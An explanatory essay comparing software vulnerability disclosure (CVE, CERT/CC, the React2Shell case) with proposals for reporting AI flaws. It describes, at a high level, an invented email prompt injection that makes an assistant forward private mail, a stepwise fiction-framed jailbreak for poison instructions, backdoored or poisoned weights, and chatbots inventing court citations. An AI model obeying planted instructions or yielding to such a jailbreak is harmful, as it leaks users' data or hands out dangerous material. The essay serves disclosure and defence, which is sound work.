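# Reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems, compared with software security

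## How software vulnerabilities are reported and disclosed

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read or alter data without permission, or to stop the product from working. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses, and over several decades the software industry has developed a process for handling their reports. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the product, and the details are then published under an identification number that everyone uses.

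Artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain ordinary software, so they have ordinary software vulnerabilities. They also fail in ways that nobody had in mind when the process for reporting and disclosing those vulnerabilities took shape. A chatbot may give instructions that its developer meant it to withhold, or serve some people worse than others, and it may do so on one try but not the next. It is hard to judge whether such failures fit the existing process or need their own categories and criteria without knowing how the process works for software and the assumptions behind it.

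### From a bug to a public record

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), a researcher tells the software's maker about a vulnerability first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines CVD as a process for reducing attackers' advantage while a vulnerability still awaits a remedy. Publishing before a remedy exists gives attackers information that defenders cannot yet act on, but never publishing leaves users unaware of what they are exposed to. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that often acts as an intermediary between researchers and makers, admits that no formula gets this balance right. The usual compromise is an embargo, a period in which the people who know about the vulnerability keep it secret while the maker works on a fix.

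CERT/CC divides the process into six phases. Someone discovers the vulnerability, and someone, often the same person, reports it to the maker. The maker verifies the report and triages it, deciding how urgent it is relative to others in the queue. The maker then develops and tests a fix, the public learns of the vulnerability and the fix together, and everyone who runs the product has to install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in if a case involves many companies or if the finder and the maker are in dispute.

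The same vulnerability can appear in many products under different descriptions, and administrators need to know whether those descriptions refer to the same problem. To help them, the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gives each known software vulnerability its own number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many are software makers that number the vulnerabilities in their own products; others are research groups, national response teams and bug bounty companies. There were more than 500 CNAs in May 2026, according to the CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026).

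Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose remit most closely covers a product, often the product's maker, gets the first opportunity to number a vulnerability in it. If that CNA declines to number a published vulnerability, or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body within the programme must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if it is, direct another CNA to number it. The programme does not prescribe a disclosure policy, so companies and researchers settle embargoes and deadlines between themselves.

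### React2Shell

In late 2025 one vulnerability went through all of these stages in about a week, with dated records at nearly every one.

React is a free library, first built at Meta, that developers use to make the visible parts of websites. Some of it runs on the website's server. When a visitor's browser needs the server to do something, React packs the request into a message and sends it to the server, where React unpacks it into a function call. This unpacking is called deserialisation. Lachlan Davidson, a developer, found that the unpacking code did not properly check incoming messages. Someone with no account on the site could send a specially made message and have the server run code of their choosing. React (2025) warned in its advisory *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* that even sites with no such server functions might be open to the attack.

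Davidson reported the bug on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports that meet its rules. A bounty gives finders a reason to report privately. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* relays the view that having a bounty programme indicates a mature response by the software maker. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view because it runs bounties for other companies.

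Meta's security researchers confirmed the report on 30 November, and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team delayed publication because several other products depend on the vulnerable code, including Next.js, a web framework maintained by the company Vercel. The team spent the next two days working with hosting companies and open-source projects to test the fix and put temporary protections in front of customers' sites. According to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, much of the coordination depended on the personal contacts that Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, had at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. Tariq thought the industry needed something more reliable than personal contacts.

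Meta, which is a CNA, assigned the vulnerability the number CVE-2025-55182 itself. According to the full record, copied in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025), Meta had reserved the number on 8 August, months before anyone reported the bug (presumably as one of a stock of unused numbers), and attached it to this bug on 2 December. The same day, GitHub, another CNA, reserved a second number, CVE-2025-66478, for the bug as it appears in Next.js. That number lasted about 25 hours, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists it as a rejected duplicate. When several products are vulnerable because they share code, the CVE rules allow one number for all of them.

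A CVE number identifies a single vulnerability. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. Meta recorded this vulnerability as CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 5,858 vulnerabilities of that type in 2026, so developers can learn from thousands of other people's bugs how to avoid the mistake.

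Meta also gave the vulnerability a severity score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard formula for rating software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An attacker could exploit it over the network without an account, special difficulty or any help from a user, and could do serious damage to the secrecy and correctness of data and to the running of the service.

The repaired versions, the advisory and the CVE record were all published on 3 December. A CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing a vulnerability that has a CVE number, and should do so within 24. The CVE rules require a record to include at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the vulnerability, a prose description, and a link to a public source other than the record itself. The record for this vulnerability, which soon became known as React2Shell, covers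 three packages in versions 19.0.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0. React withheld further technical details until the fix had rolled out.

That gained very little time. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the first real public exploit to around 30 hours after disclosure. The security firm Rapid7 confirmed on the afternoon of 4 December that it worked (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025), and Davidson then released his own exploit. On 5 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the vulnerability to its list of those under active attack. CISA first set a repair deadline of 26 December, then on 9 December moved it forward to 12 December, according to the change log in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025). By the middle of the month, CyberScoop reported, attacks had hit more than 60 organisations and nearly 200 valid exploits were public. The patch was available throughout,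 but it protected only the servers whose owners had installed it.

This example makes the disclosure system look better than it usually is. Meta and Vercel are rich companies, and their staff worked through a weekend on a bug with the highest possible severity score. CERT/CC expects complicated vulnerabilities and cases with many parties to take longer, and a leak becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts.

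Analysts at NIST, the US standards institute, used to aim to examine every CVE and add their own severity score and list of affected products in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). For React2Shell, they added the weakness type and the affected versions of Next.js on 5 December, but the severity score of 10.0 came from Meta. NIST now examines only CVEs that meet certain criteria. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that it also no longer routinely issues its own score where the CNA has already supplied one. NIST made these changes because of the volume of filings, which rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the forecast for 2026 from 43,757 new CVEs to 65,632, and attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations rather than to worse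 software. NIST's changes mean that for many vulnerabilities the public now gets only the maker's own description and score.

### What the system takes for granted

One report of React2Shell could lead to a worldwide fix because the vulnerability met five conditions. It was a single, separable fault, Meta could reproduce it, it affected specific versions of a specific product, it broke that product's security, and a patch removed it. The CVE rules include some of these conditions. Others are only customary, which makes them easier to overlook.

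Giving each vulnerability one number requires a way to count vulnerabilities. The CVE Program counts them separately if they are "Independently Fixable". Bugs that a maker could repair separately get their own numbers, while conditions that cause trouble only in combination share one. When a CNA cannot tell whether bugs are independently fixable, it should assign a single number. GitHub's rejected number shows that experienced people can miscount even in software, but also that the test settles the count quickly when they can point to shared code.

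To triage a report, the maker needs to be able to reproduce the problem. CERT/CC notes that this can be difficult or impossible when a report doesn't describe the problem in enough detail. The maker can do little with such a report. With most software, the same input to the same version has the same effect, so Meta could confirm Davidson's report within a day, and Rapid7 could check a stranger's exploit soon after it appeared.

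The product and version fields are essential. An administrator who runs React 19.1.1 can see from them that she has to upgrade and that 19.1.2 is sufficient. The record lists Meta as the vendor, although React had moved to a separate foundation in October, and the discrepancy doesn't seem to have confused anyone.

The CVE Program counts something as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether data and programs stay as they should be) or availability (whether the service runs). React2Shell harmed all three. A page that loads with the wrong colours is just a bug, because it affects none of them. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". This part is much looser, because it depends on what the policy is and on who decides whether an implicit one exists.

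A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if no patch exists. CNAs should assign it a CVE number whether or not a fix is available, even when the maker has stopped supporting the product. The embargo, however, depends on the assumption that the flaw can be fixed, because keeping it secret for a limited time makes sense if there is a remedy at the end. CERT/CC accepts other remedies but calls a patch the ideal one. React2Shell shows the difference between a patch and a lesser remedy. Upgrading removed the bug, while Vercel's web filter only made it harder to reach. When Vercel offered $50,000 for each verified way around the filter, researchers found 20 and collected $1 million.

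In *Securing AI*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, identified several problems with applying these practices to machine-learning systems. These systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following logic written by a programmer, so weaknesses are hard to locate exactly. Fixes are often partial, and they cost money or reduce performance; some systems may remain vulnerable. A model that has adapted to one user can have a weakness that no other copy shares, so the version field cannot reliably identify which copies are affected. CSET also found that the attacks often failed, and considered them more a warning than a practical threat. That judgement predates the widespread use of chat assistants and concerned attacks that could fail because the lighting changed.

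### AI terms and three invented findings

Many current AI products are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by writing the continuation piece by piece. Products usually choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The model receives the maker's standing instructions together with the user's question and any document the user wants read, all as text. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it search files, browse websites, run code or send messages. It can work through a task with many steps without asking about each one.

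A safeguard is anything the maker adds to stop a model from doing what it should not, such as training it to refuse certain requests, screening questions and answers with a second program, or limiting which tools an agent may use. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The two are easy to confuse because both work through words, but in a prompt injection a third party plants the text, on a web page or in a document, and the user is usually the victim. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do, and an internal red team is a company's staff doing this to its own systems.

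In this invented example, a company sells an AI email assistant, an agent that reads the user's inbox, answers questions, drafts replies and sends them. Three people each report a finding to the company.

Finding A is a prompt injection delivered by email. A stranger sends the user a message containing white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to collect the user's recent correspondence and forward it to the stranger's address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text along with everything else and forwards the correspondence.

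Finding B is a jailbreak. A user tells the assistant that she is writing a novel, asks for one small step at a time, and gets instructions for making a poison, which the assistant's developer has forbidden it to give. She uses her own account, and nobody's mail leaks.

Finding C involves no attacker. Someone gives the assistant the same few hundred requests twice, changing only the details that suggest which group the writer belongs to, and one group gets answers that are shorter and more often wrong. No single answer looks strange, so the difference appears only when someone compares the two sets.

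## Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents in AI systems

A company that receives findings A, B and C has to work out what kind of problem each one is before it can decide who should deal with it. People who work on AI reporting mostly use four terms for this: flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident.

| Term | Meaning | Does it need an attacker? | Must something have gone wrong already? |
|---|---|---|---|
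| Vulnerability | A weakness in a product that someone can exploit to break its security | Yes, at least a possible one | No |
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | No | No |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | No | No |
| Incident | A real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation | No | Yes |

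*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting form that uses the same four terms and treats "flaw" as the broadest. It defines vulnerability and hazard almost identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The main difference is that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard". The older meaning of vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit, is more useful because embargoes exist to keep information from people who could exploit the weakness.

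One problem can fit several of these terms. React2Shell was a vulnerability, and therefore also a hazard, from the day React released the faulty code, and it led to an incident at each organisation that attackers broke into. Whether something is a hazard also depends on where people use the system. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green. That confusion matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

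Incidents can happen without any vulnerability. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs citing decisions that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the false citations harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. Before the briefs reached a court, the chatbots' behavior could have been called a hazard but not an incident. "Flaw" is more precise because, unlike "hazard", it means that the chatbots were doing something they shouldn't. A tester can also report a flaw before anyone has exploited it or been harmed by it.

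Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm is only plausible, it calls the event a hazard. A harmless breach of a company's rules can therefore be an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition but not under the OECD's. Bieringer and colleagues use a security definition that includes events that only potentially endanger a system. Because of these differences alone, counts of "AI incidents" from different databases are not comparable.

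### The problem with patches

The case for changing disclosure started with attacks on AI systems and the difficulty of fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. *Securing AI*, a CSET report (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), uses image classifiers as its main example. An attacker can fool these programs by adding a faint pattern of noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this needed additional training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and the noise still fooled it more than half the time.

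A defence can also make a different attack easier. For example, a classifier that attackers can no longer trick into missing a tank may become easier to trick into detecting one that isn't there. Some fixes are possible but too expensive. OpenAI found a bug in GPT-3 but decided that fixing it did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

Lohn and Hoffman concluded that reports should go to users as well as makers, since users would often decide whether to accept the risk. They wanted disclosures to focus on limiting the damage, and to include working attacks so that security teams could test their own copies of the system. They also noted that the UK government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is vulnerable by design, because fixing one of them does not make the software more secure. If governments applied that reasoning to machine learning, users of many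 systems would never hear about the risks.

All of this would help with the hidden instructions in an email (finding A), but it would do little about some people getting worse answers (finding C), where there is no attacker.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a process that would include such cases. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They chose not to rely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for everything because many of the failures people care about, such as bias, do not break a product's security, and because a single mistake proves little when everyone expects a model to make some.

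A user who reports that a spam filter let through one bad email has told the maker almost nothing, and even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data. An easy method for getting past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Makers of AI systems would also consider some outputs unacceptable even if they occurred only once.

Cattell and colleagues propose a process that borrows much from coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) and includes a counterpart to the CVE list, called Common Flaws and Exposures. The main change is that they would judge each system against its own documentation, whereas the CVE Program applies one definition of vulnerability to every product. The maker would have to publish an extended model card, a document that describes a model, covering the whole system. Under "intent", the card would state what the system is for and how well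 it should perform. Under "scope", it would list the system's limits, including known problems that the maker will not or cannot solve in the next year.

An image generator may be intended to produce pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias, and a malware detector may be intended to have a false-alarm rate of 0.001. Because intended behaviour differs between products, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one and not in another. For example, if a maker warns that its bare model may produce hate speech, such output is not a flaw. Another maker might put a filter around the same model and promise that it blocks hate speech, and any hate speech from that product would then be a flaw.

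A reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have given, and an argument that they violate the card. The maker checks whether the samples support the argument, ideally with software that reruns them. The maker then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It can reject the report at either point, ask for more data, or object that the samples are unrepresentative.

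The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. In ordinary CVD, a reporter whose finding the maker rejects can publish it and try to persuade others. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because a reporter can make a sound system look biased by choosing the samples, and a maker can dismiss a valid report by pointing to data that nobody else has seen. The panel could examine the maker's confidential data and rule without releasing them.

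No model card can list everything that people do with a general-purpose model, so the proposal has a "common use" rule. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, the maker has to add that purpose to the card and accept reports about it. If a report concerns a use that is not yet on the card, the panel decides whether the use is common, assesses how serious and widespread the harm is, and asks the maker about technical constraints. It can then accept the report, recommend a change to the card or a temporary protection, or call for publication even though the use is out of scope. Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold for common use undefined, as "X%" of users or "Y" deployments. They also acknowledge that model cards have no standard form, although the process depends on them.

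The process had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 people took part, submitting 200 reports about OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and winning a total of $7,400. The judges asked whether a reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic problem.

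The participants were used to software security, where one working attack is enough, and many brought single jailbreaks. During the first day the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples alongside $500 prizes for systematic failures. So many jailbreaks came in that the judges had stopped paying for them by the end of the day. Volunteers helped participants put their case. The trial was a reasonable test of flaw reports, but a poor test of an independent panel because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes.

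### Where "Mind the Gap" goes further

Bieringer and colleagues consider only attacks, where software disclosure ought to work best, and leave out bias and honest mistakes. They still think adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail". The version of their paper with figures from June 2025 lists seven differences between AI security and ordinary cybersecurity.

Several differences between AI and software vulnerabilities arise because attackers usually reach an AI system through data rather than through a faulty line of code. There are countless ways to alter an input, so every query is a potential incident. Defences are immature, so the developer may have no fix to release when an embargo ends. It can be impossible to prove whether bad behaviour came from the training data, from a model that the company reused or from the company's own code, so each team can easily assume the problem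 is another's. Companies also adapt one model to very different tasks, and a flaw that is trivial in one task may be dangerous in another.

Companies rarely share their models and data, which makes checking harder. The boundary with ordinary security is also blurred. A thief can copy a model's file, or can ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers. Practitioners tend to record both as a leaked model, although the remedies are different.

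Bieringer and colleagues' most radical proposal follows from the remaining difference, that almost every model is open to the same broad kinds of attack. They see little point in collecting more reports that these weaknesses exist, and would rather collect evidence of which ones attackers use, and against what. Companies would publish harmful inputs in batches, which would give makers time to adapt without a separate embargo for each input. To protect trade secrets, a company could reproduce its problem on a public model, and an independent body would confirm that the substitute behaves like the original. This depends on knowing the root cause, which they accept may be impossible to find.

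They are right about models in general, but the argument is weaker for products. Any language model may follow planted instructions to some extent, but the email company still needs to hear about finding A, because its assistant forwards private mail without asking and the company could make it ask. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) points out that Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code of their choosing. Someone had to report that particular weakness, even though the general one was well known.

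Many of these difficulties also predate the current AI boom. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, drawn from a study in 2014 and 2015. The list includes systems that outsiders cannot see into, components that nobody can inspect, products that are hard to update, and makers who are unprepared for vulnerability reports. CERT/CC now applies it to AI too, though it concedes that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in AI would mean.

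CERT/CC has since begun to extend its own process. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, announced in *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that reports from the FLARE-AI form can go into CERT/CC's existing case system. CERT/CC staff will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. How well this works is unknown, but the "doomed to fail" judgment now seems premature.

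### Broad or narrow?

Some organisations that assign CVE numbers use criteria much stricter than the definition of a flaw. Under the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, for software built around the Erlang programming language, a problem must be in a released product, an attacker must be able to trigger it, it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it must violate the intended security model.

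Piao and colleagues argue for applying this kind of test to AI. If a command leaks private data, the victim is harmed in the same way whether the command exploited a database or a language model, so AI needs no category of its own. The new development, in their view, is that people expect AI companies to prevent every kind of harm, whereas nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive or false text.

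The comparison is less convincing when the product writes the text, since a chatbot can invent a false citation, whereas a spell-checker only tidies up one the lawyer wrote. A narrow test also misses many incidents. Piao and colleagues compared the policies of 264 AI companies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in that group. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems.

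Those figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on the press, which notices misinformation more readily than a security hole that a company has quietly fixed. Over a third of the companies had no reporting channel for anything, and most of the others did not mention AI, so not all of the other 95 per cent had considered these problems and refused to accept reports of them. Even so, someone with a finding like C has very few places to report it.

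A broad definition could admit almost any complaint, since "other unwanted effects" could include a chatbot's tone, and a reporter could appeal to some implicit policy. The DEF CON judges rejected most reports because they required evidence and a conflict with the documentation. But McGregor and colleagues describe each decision as a small peer review. The judges needed legal experts and had to work out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal in one country but normal in another. McGregor and colleagues expect the makers of widely used models to receive more varied reports than the DEF CON hackers submitted.

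The broad definition is still better for deciding what people may report, provided that it does not also determine how the company responds. A company can accept a report of bias without embargoing it or treating it as a security emergency. If the company tells people not to send such reports, it cannot triage them. Accepting more kinds of reports does create extra work, so a small company may reasonably limit reports to the uses it supports.

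### Who sets the policy?

Software security has always relied on implicit policies. The definitions of a vulnerability in the CVE rules and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* both cover violations of implicit as well as explicit security policies. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" in almost the same words, but extend the definition beyond security to include safety and other undesirable effects.

Christey and Harris (2009), in *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, a draft written for the CWE catalogue, show how an analyst can infer a policy that nobody wrote down. They distinguish the policy a developer intended from the one the code carries out, and say that a vulnerability may exist where the two differ. In their example, a web page displays messages from users. The developer never states that messages may not contain scripts, but one line of code tries to block them, which reveals the intention.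 The check only catches a script at the start of a line, so an attacker can get past it by putting the script elsewhere.

The same method works for an AI model with safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for poison recipes, the refusals are good evidence that the developer has a policy against providing such recipes. There is no such evidence if the developer never thought about the problem.

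If the maker writes the policy, everyone can read it in advance, and no company is held to promises it didn't make. But a company that promises very little would have very few flaws, and a company can remove a flaw by editing its policy, as happened at DEF CON. OLMo's model card was so broad that it seemed to support legal advice, and a participant showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The developers then changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues defend the change because it warns responsible users against this use, which is fair, but users who never read model cards would have noticed no difference.

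Cattell and colleagues answer this with the common-use rule and the independent panel. They suggest that the panels of outside experts planned for AI audits could also settle these disputes. Both measures would limit the maker's control, but someone still has to appoint the panel and persuade companies to obey it. Even a well-written card leaves hard cases. For example, a moderation system may be meant both to treat political groups equally and to remove abuse, and these aims conflict if one group posts more abuse.

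Where an AI system's maker has not stated a policy, the law can supply one. The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and a company cannot remove these protections by rewriting a model card. For complaints that neither the law nor the documentation covers, such as those about a chatbot's tone, the maker's judgement will probably prevail until an outside body has the authority to overrule it.

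### Sorting findings A, B and C

Finding A is a vulnerability even under the strict test. The assistant is on the market, a stranger can trigger the problem by sending an email, and the attack leaks private correspondence, which violates the assistant's security model. It is also a flaw and a hazard. If the person reporting it tried the attack only on a test mailbox, no one has been harmed, but there is an incident as soon as a real user's mail leaks.

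Finding B is a flaw, because the developer has forbidden the assistant to give instructions for making poison. It is not a vulnerability under the strict definition, because nobody's data leaked and the service kept running. Under CERT/CC's definition, it is a vulnerability if a ban on dangerous instructions counts as a *security* policy, and reasonable people disagree about whether it does. The finding is a hazard if the instructions work and would help someone who meant to use them. Because the user obtained forbidden material, Longpre and colleagues could already call it an incident, while the OECD would do so only if it led to harm.

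Finding C is a flaw if the company promised equal service, the law requires it, or a panel accepts that users commonly rely on it. It is not a vulnerability in any ordinary sense, because nobody is exploiting anything. The company may reply that the few hundred requests were unrepresentative, so the reporter would need to show how she chose them. The test harmed no one, but the assistant is already on sale, and real customers may be receiving unequal service. None of them would know, because each sees only her own answers.

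## Whether an AI model can have a CVE

Suppose the company that sells the email assistant rents its language model from another firm and writes only the software that fetches the mail, builds the prompts and sends the replies. A CVE record has to list an affected product, which for the planted email in finding A could be the assistant or the model inside it. The choice matters because other companies build on the same model. They all have to check their own products if the record lists the model, but most of them will never see a record that lists the assistant instead.

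Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules does not directly settle whether an AI model can have a CVE. It forbids CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based only on the type of technology, and gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. A CNA therefore can't refuse a number merely because the product is a model, but it can refuse if the finding fails the tests that apply to all other products.

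### The ordinary tests

A CNA first decides whether there is a vulnerability. Under the programme's definition, it can count either harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a violation of a security policy. Either way, there should be some effect on security, such as giving an attacker more access. If the product's maker says a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should normally accept that.

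The CNA should then assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of the vulnerability, somebody has published it or is likely to, and the product falls within the CNA's remit. CNAs should not assign numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, such as models that a company only uses internally. They should disclose vulnerabilities that could cause significant harm or that people other than the maker need to assess or act on.

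This leaves a lot to judgement. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign the CVE number anyway, so that people at least have a common name for the issue they disagree about.

### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, thinks a model is almost always the wrong product to name. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three groups:

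- **Faults in the software that loads or serves a model.** An example is a web service that handles users' sessions insecurely. These deserve CVEs, but for that software.
- **Tampering in the supply chain.** Someone may alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), poison a dataset or break into the site that hosts the files. NVIDIA would mostly deal with this by checking where files come from.
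- **Statistical behaviour.** Models memorise some of their training data, show bias and respond badly to crafted inputs. NVIDIA regards these as properties of models in general, which application designers have to allow for.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and if a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can write part of the query herself. In the blind version, she never sees the data directly, but she can extract it one bit at a time from how the site responds. The database works correctly throughout, and the fault lies with the website that gave her access to it. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise only doing inference (producing outputs from inputs), and that the application should have caught the hostile query.

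It applies the same reasoning to copying a model by asking it many questions and to recovering private records from its training data. Some model files run hidden code when a program opens them. NVIDIA blames the file format or the framework for this, because a safer format removes the danger.

Before assigning a CVE to a model, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property. It would also ask whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE would help users find and fix it, rather than just repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in nearly every case. Its one exception is a deliberate backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding malicious samples to the training data so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears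 in its input.

### Does a jailbroken model work as designed?

Every model applies its parameters as trained on every input, so NVIDIA's point that a model does so when a jailbreak succeeds doesn't settle whether the jailbreak deserves a CVE. A backdoored model does so too, and NVIDIA accepts that it may deserve one. Similarly, servers running React ran the code that React's developers had written, and React2Shell was still a vulnerability because that code let strangers do things the developers never meant to allow.

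Developers usually do intend chat models to refuse some requests, and they train the refusals into the same weights as everything else. When a user gets past a refusal, part of the design has failed. NVIDIA's paraphrase of the CVE definition also omits the half about security policies, which a jailbreak would most plausibly fit.

The CVE rules contain a better reason for rejecting most jailbreaks, which is that a way around "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability. This makes sense for a virus scanner, which people expect to miss some viruses, and a model's refusals are unreliable in much the same way. The rule allows exceptions if the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A filter that skipped every message over a certain length would fall under the second exception, as an ordinary software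 bug. A universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, might show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, but the rules set no threshold for that.

NVIDIA makes a stronger argument when it questions whether a CVE number would be useful. Users learn very little from a record stating that a model can be jailbroken, since its competitors can be too. But the CVE programme has never required that users be able to act on a CVE. Microsoft and Google both publish CVEs for cloud vulnerabilities that need no action from customers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December.

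The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it looks. A programmer can safely accept a visitor's input by sending it to the database separately from the command. Language models receive both as one stream of text and have no equally reliable way to tell them apart. This difference matters under the CVE rules when products are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality. Each product gets its own CVE number if there was a secure way to use that functionality, but all of them share one number if there wasn't.

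Taken literally, this could put every prompt injection involving the same model under one CVE, which wouldn't help an administrator find out whether her email assistant is safe. CNAs can avoid that because the rules tell them to assign separate numbers when they are unsure. Secure use is also arguably possible, because an application can ask the user before it forwards any mail, even though it can't guarantee that its model will ignore planted text.

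### Models that other people build on

NVIDIA's advice works well if one company runs both the model and the application, but less well for open weights, which anyone can download. The "surrounding application" may then be thousands of products, made by people the model's developer doesn't know. The developer can't watch their queries, limit their access or replace a faulty version on their computers. CVE records are meant for these people, just as React's record was meant for the owners of servers that Meta couldn't patch. Open weights also suit the CVE format because a released file stays the same, while a hosted service may change every day.

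A CVE record that Amazon published in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate a model from an application. It concerns Kiro Web, an online programming tool with AI agents. An attacker could prepare content that ran commands in the user's hosted workspace when the agent repeated it to the user. According to the description, this worked with "specific models", and Amazon names five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product.

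Amazon was probably right to list its own product as the affected one, since Kiro mishandled the content and Amazon fixed the problem. But someone who has built a similar tool on GLM-5 would not find the record by looking up GLM-5 as an affected product, even though the attack depended in part on the model's behaviour.

Backdoored weights are the clearest case for a CVE that names the model itself. The problem is in one identifiable file, and everyone who has downloaded it needs to replace it. The CVE rules allow such a CVE because a product modified to be malicious may count as a vulnerability. The rules exclude general-purpose malicious code, so a model built as malware from the start would presumably not get one.

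But NVIDIA's exception is too narrow, because it requires the compromise to be deliberate. Suppose one release of an open model leaks a particular set of private records from its training data, and the next release does not. Nobody planted the flaw, but it violates confidentiality, it is specific to that release, and users who saw a CVE number for it would know to upgrade. That seems to satisfy both of NVIDIA's questions.

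### The unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has been working on this question for more than three years. It was sceptical at first, and its board gave "a model training issue" as an example of something that is not a vulnerability (CVE Program, 2023). In March 2024, workshop participants applied the proposed new CNA rules to examples of AI problems. According to the CVE Program, they concluded that there was no reason not to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in large language models. This is more permissive than NVIDIA's position but compatible with it, because NVIDIA objects that such numbers would rarely be useful.

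The workshop led to a series of meetings that became the CVE AI Working Group. According to the CVE Program's records, the group told the board in August 2024 that it had four topics. Bugs in AI tools seemed straightforward. The group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether it mattered if a customer had used a medical model for business. It also did not know how to record versions of a service that changes daily. (Amazon's record for Kiro Web uses dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026.) By December 2024 one board member was pressing for clear limits because they were concerned that outside organisations would otherwise set them.

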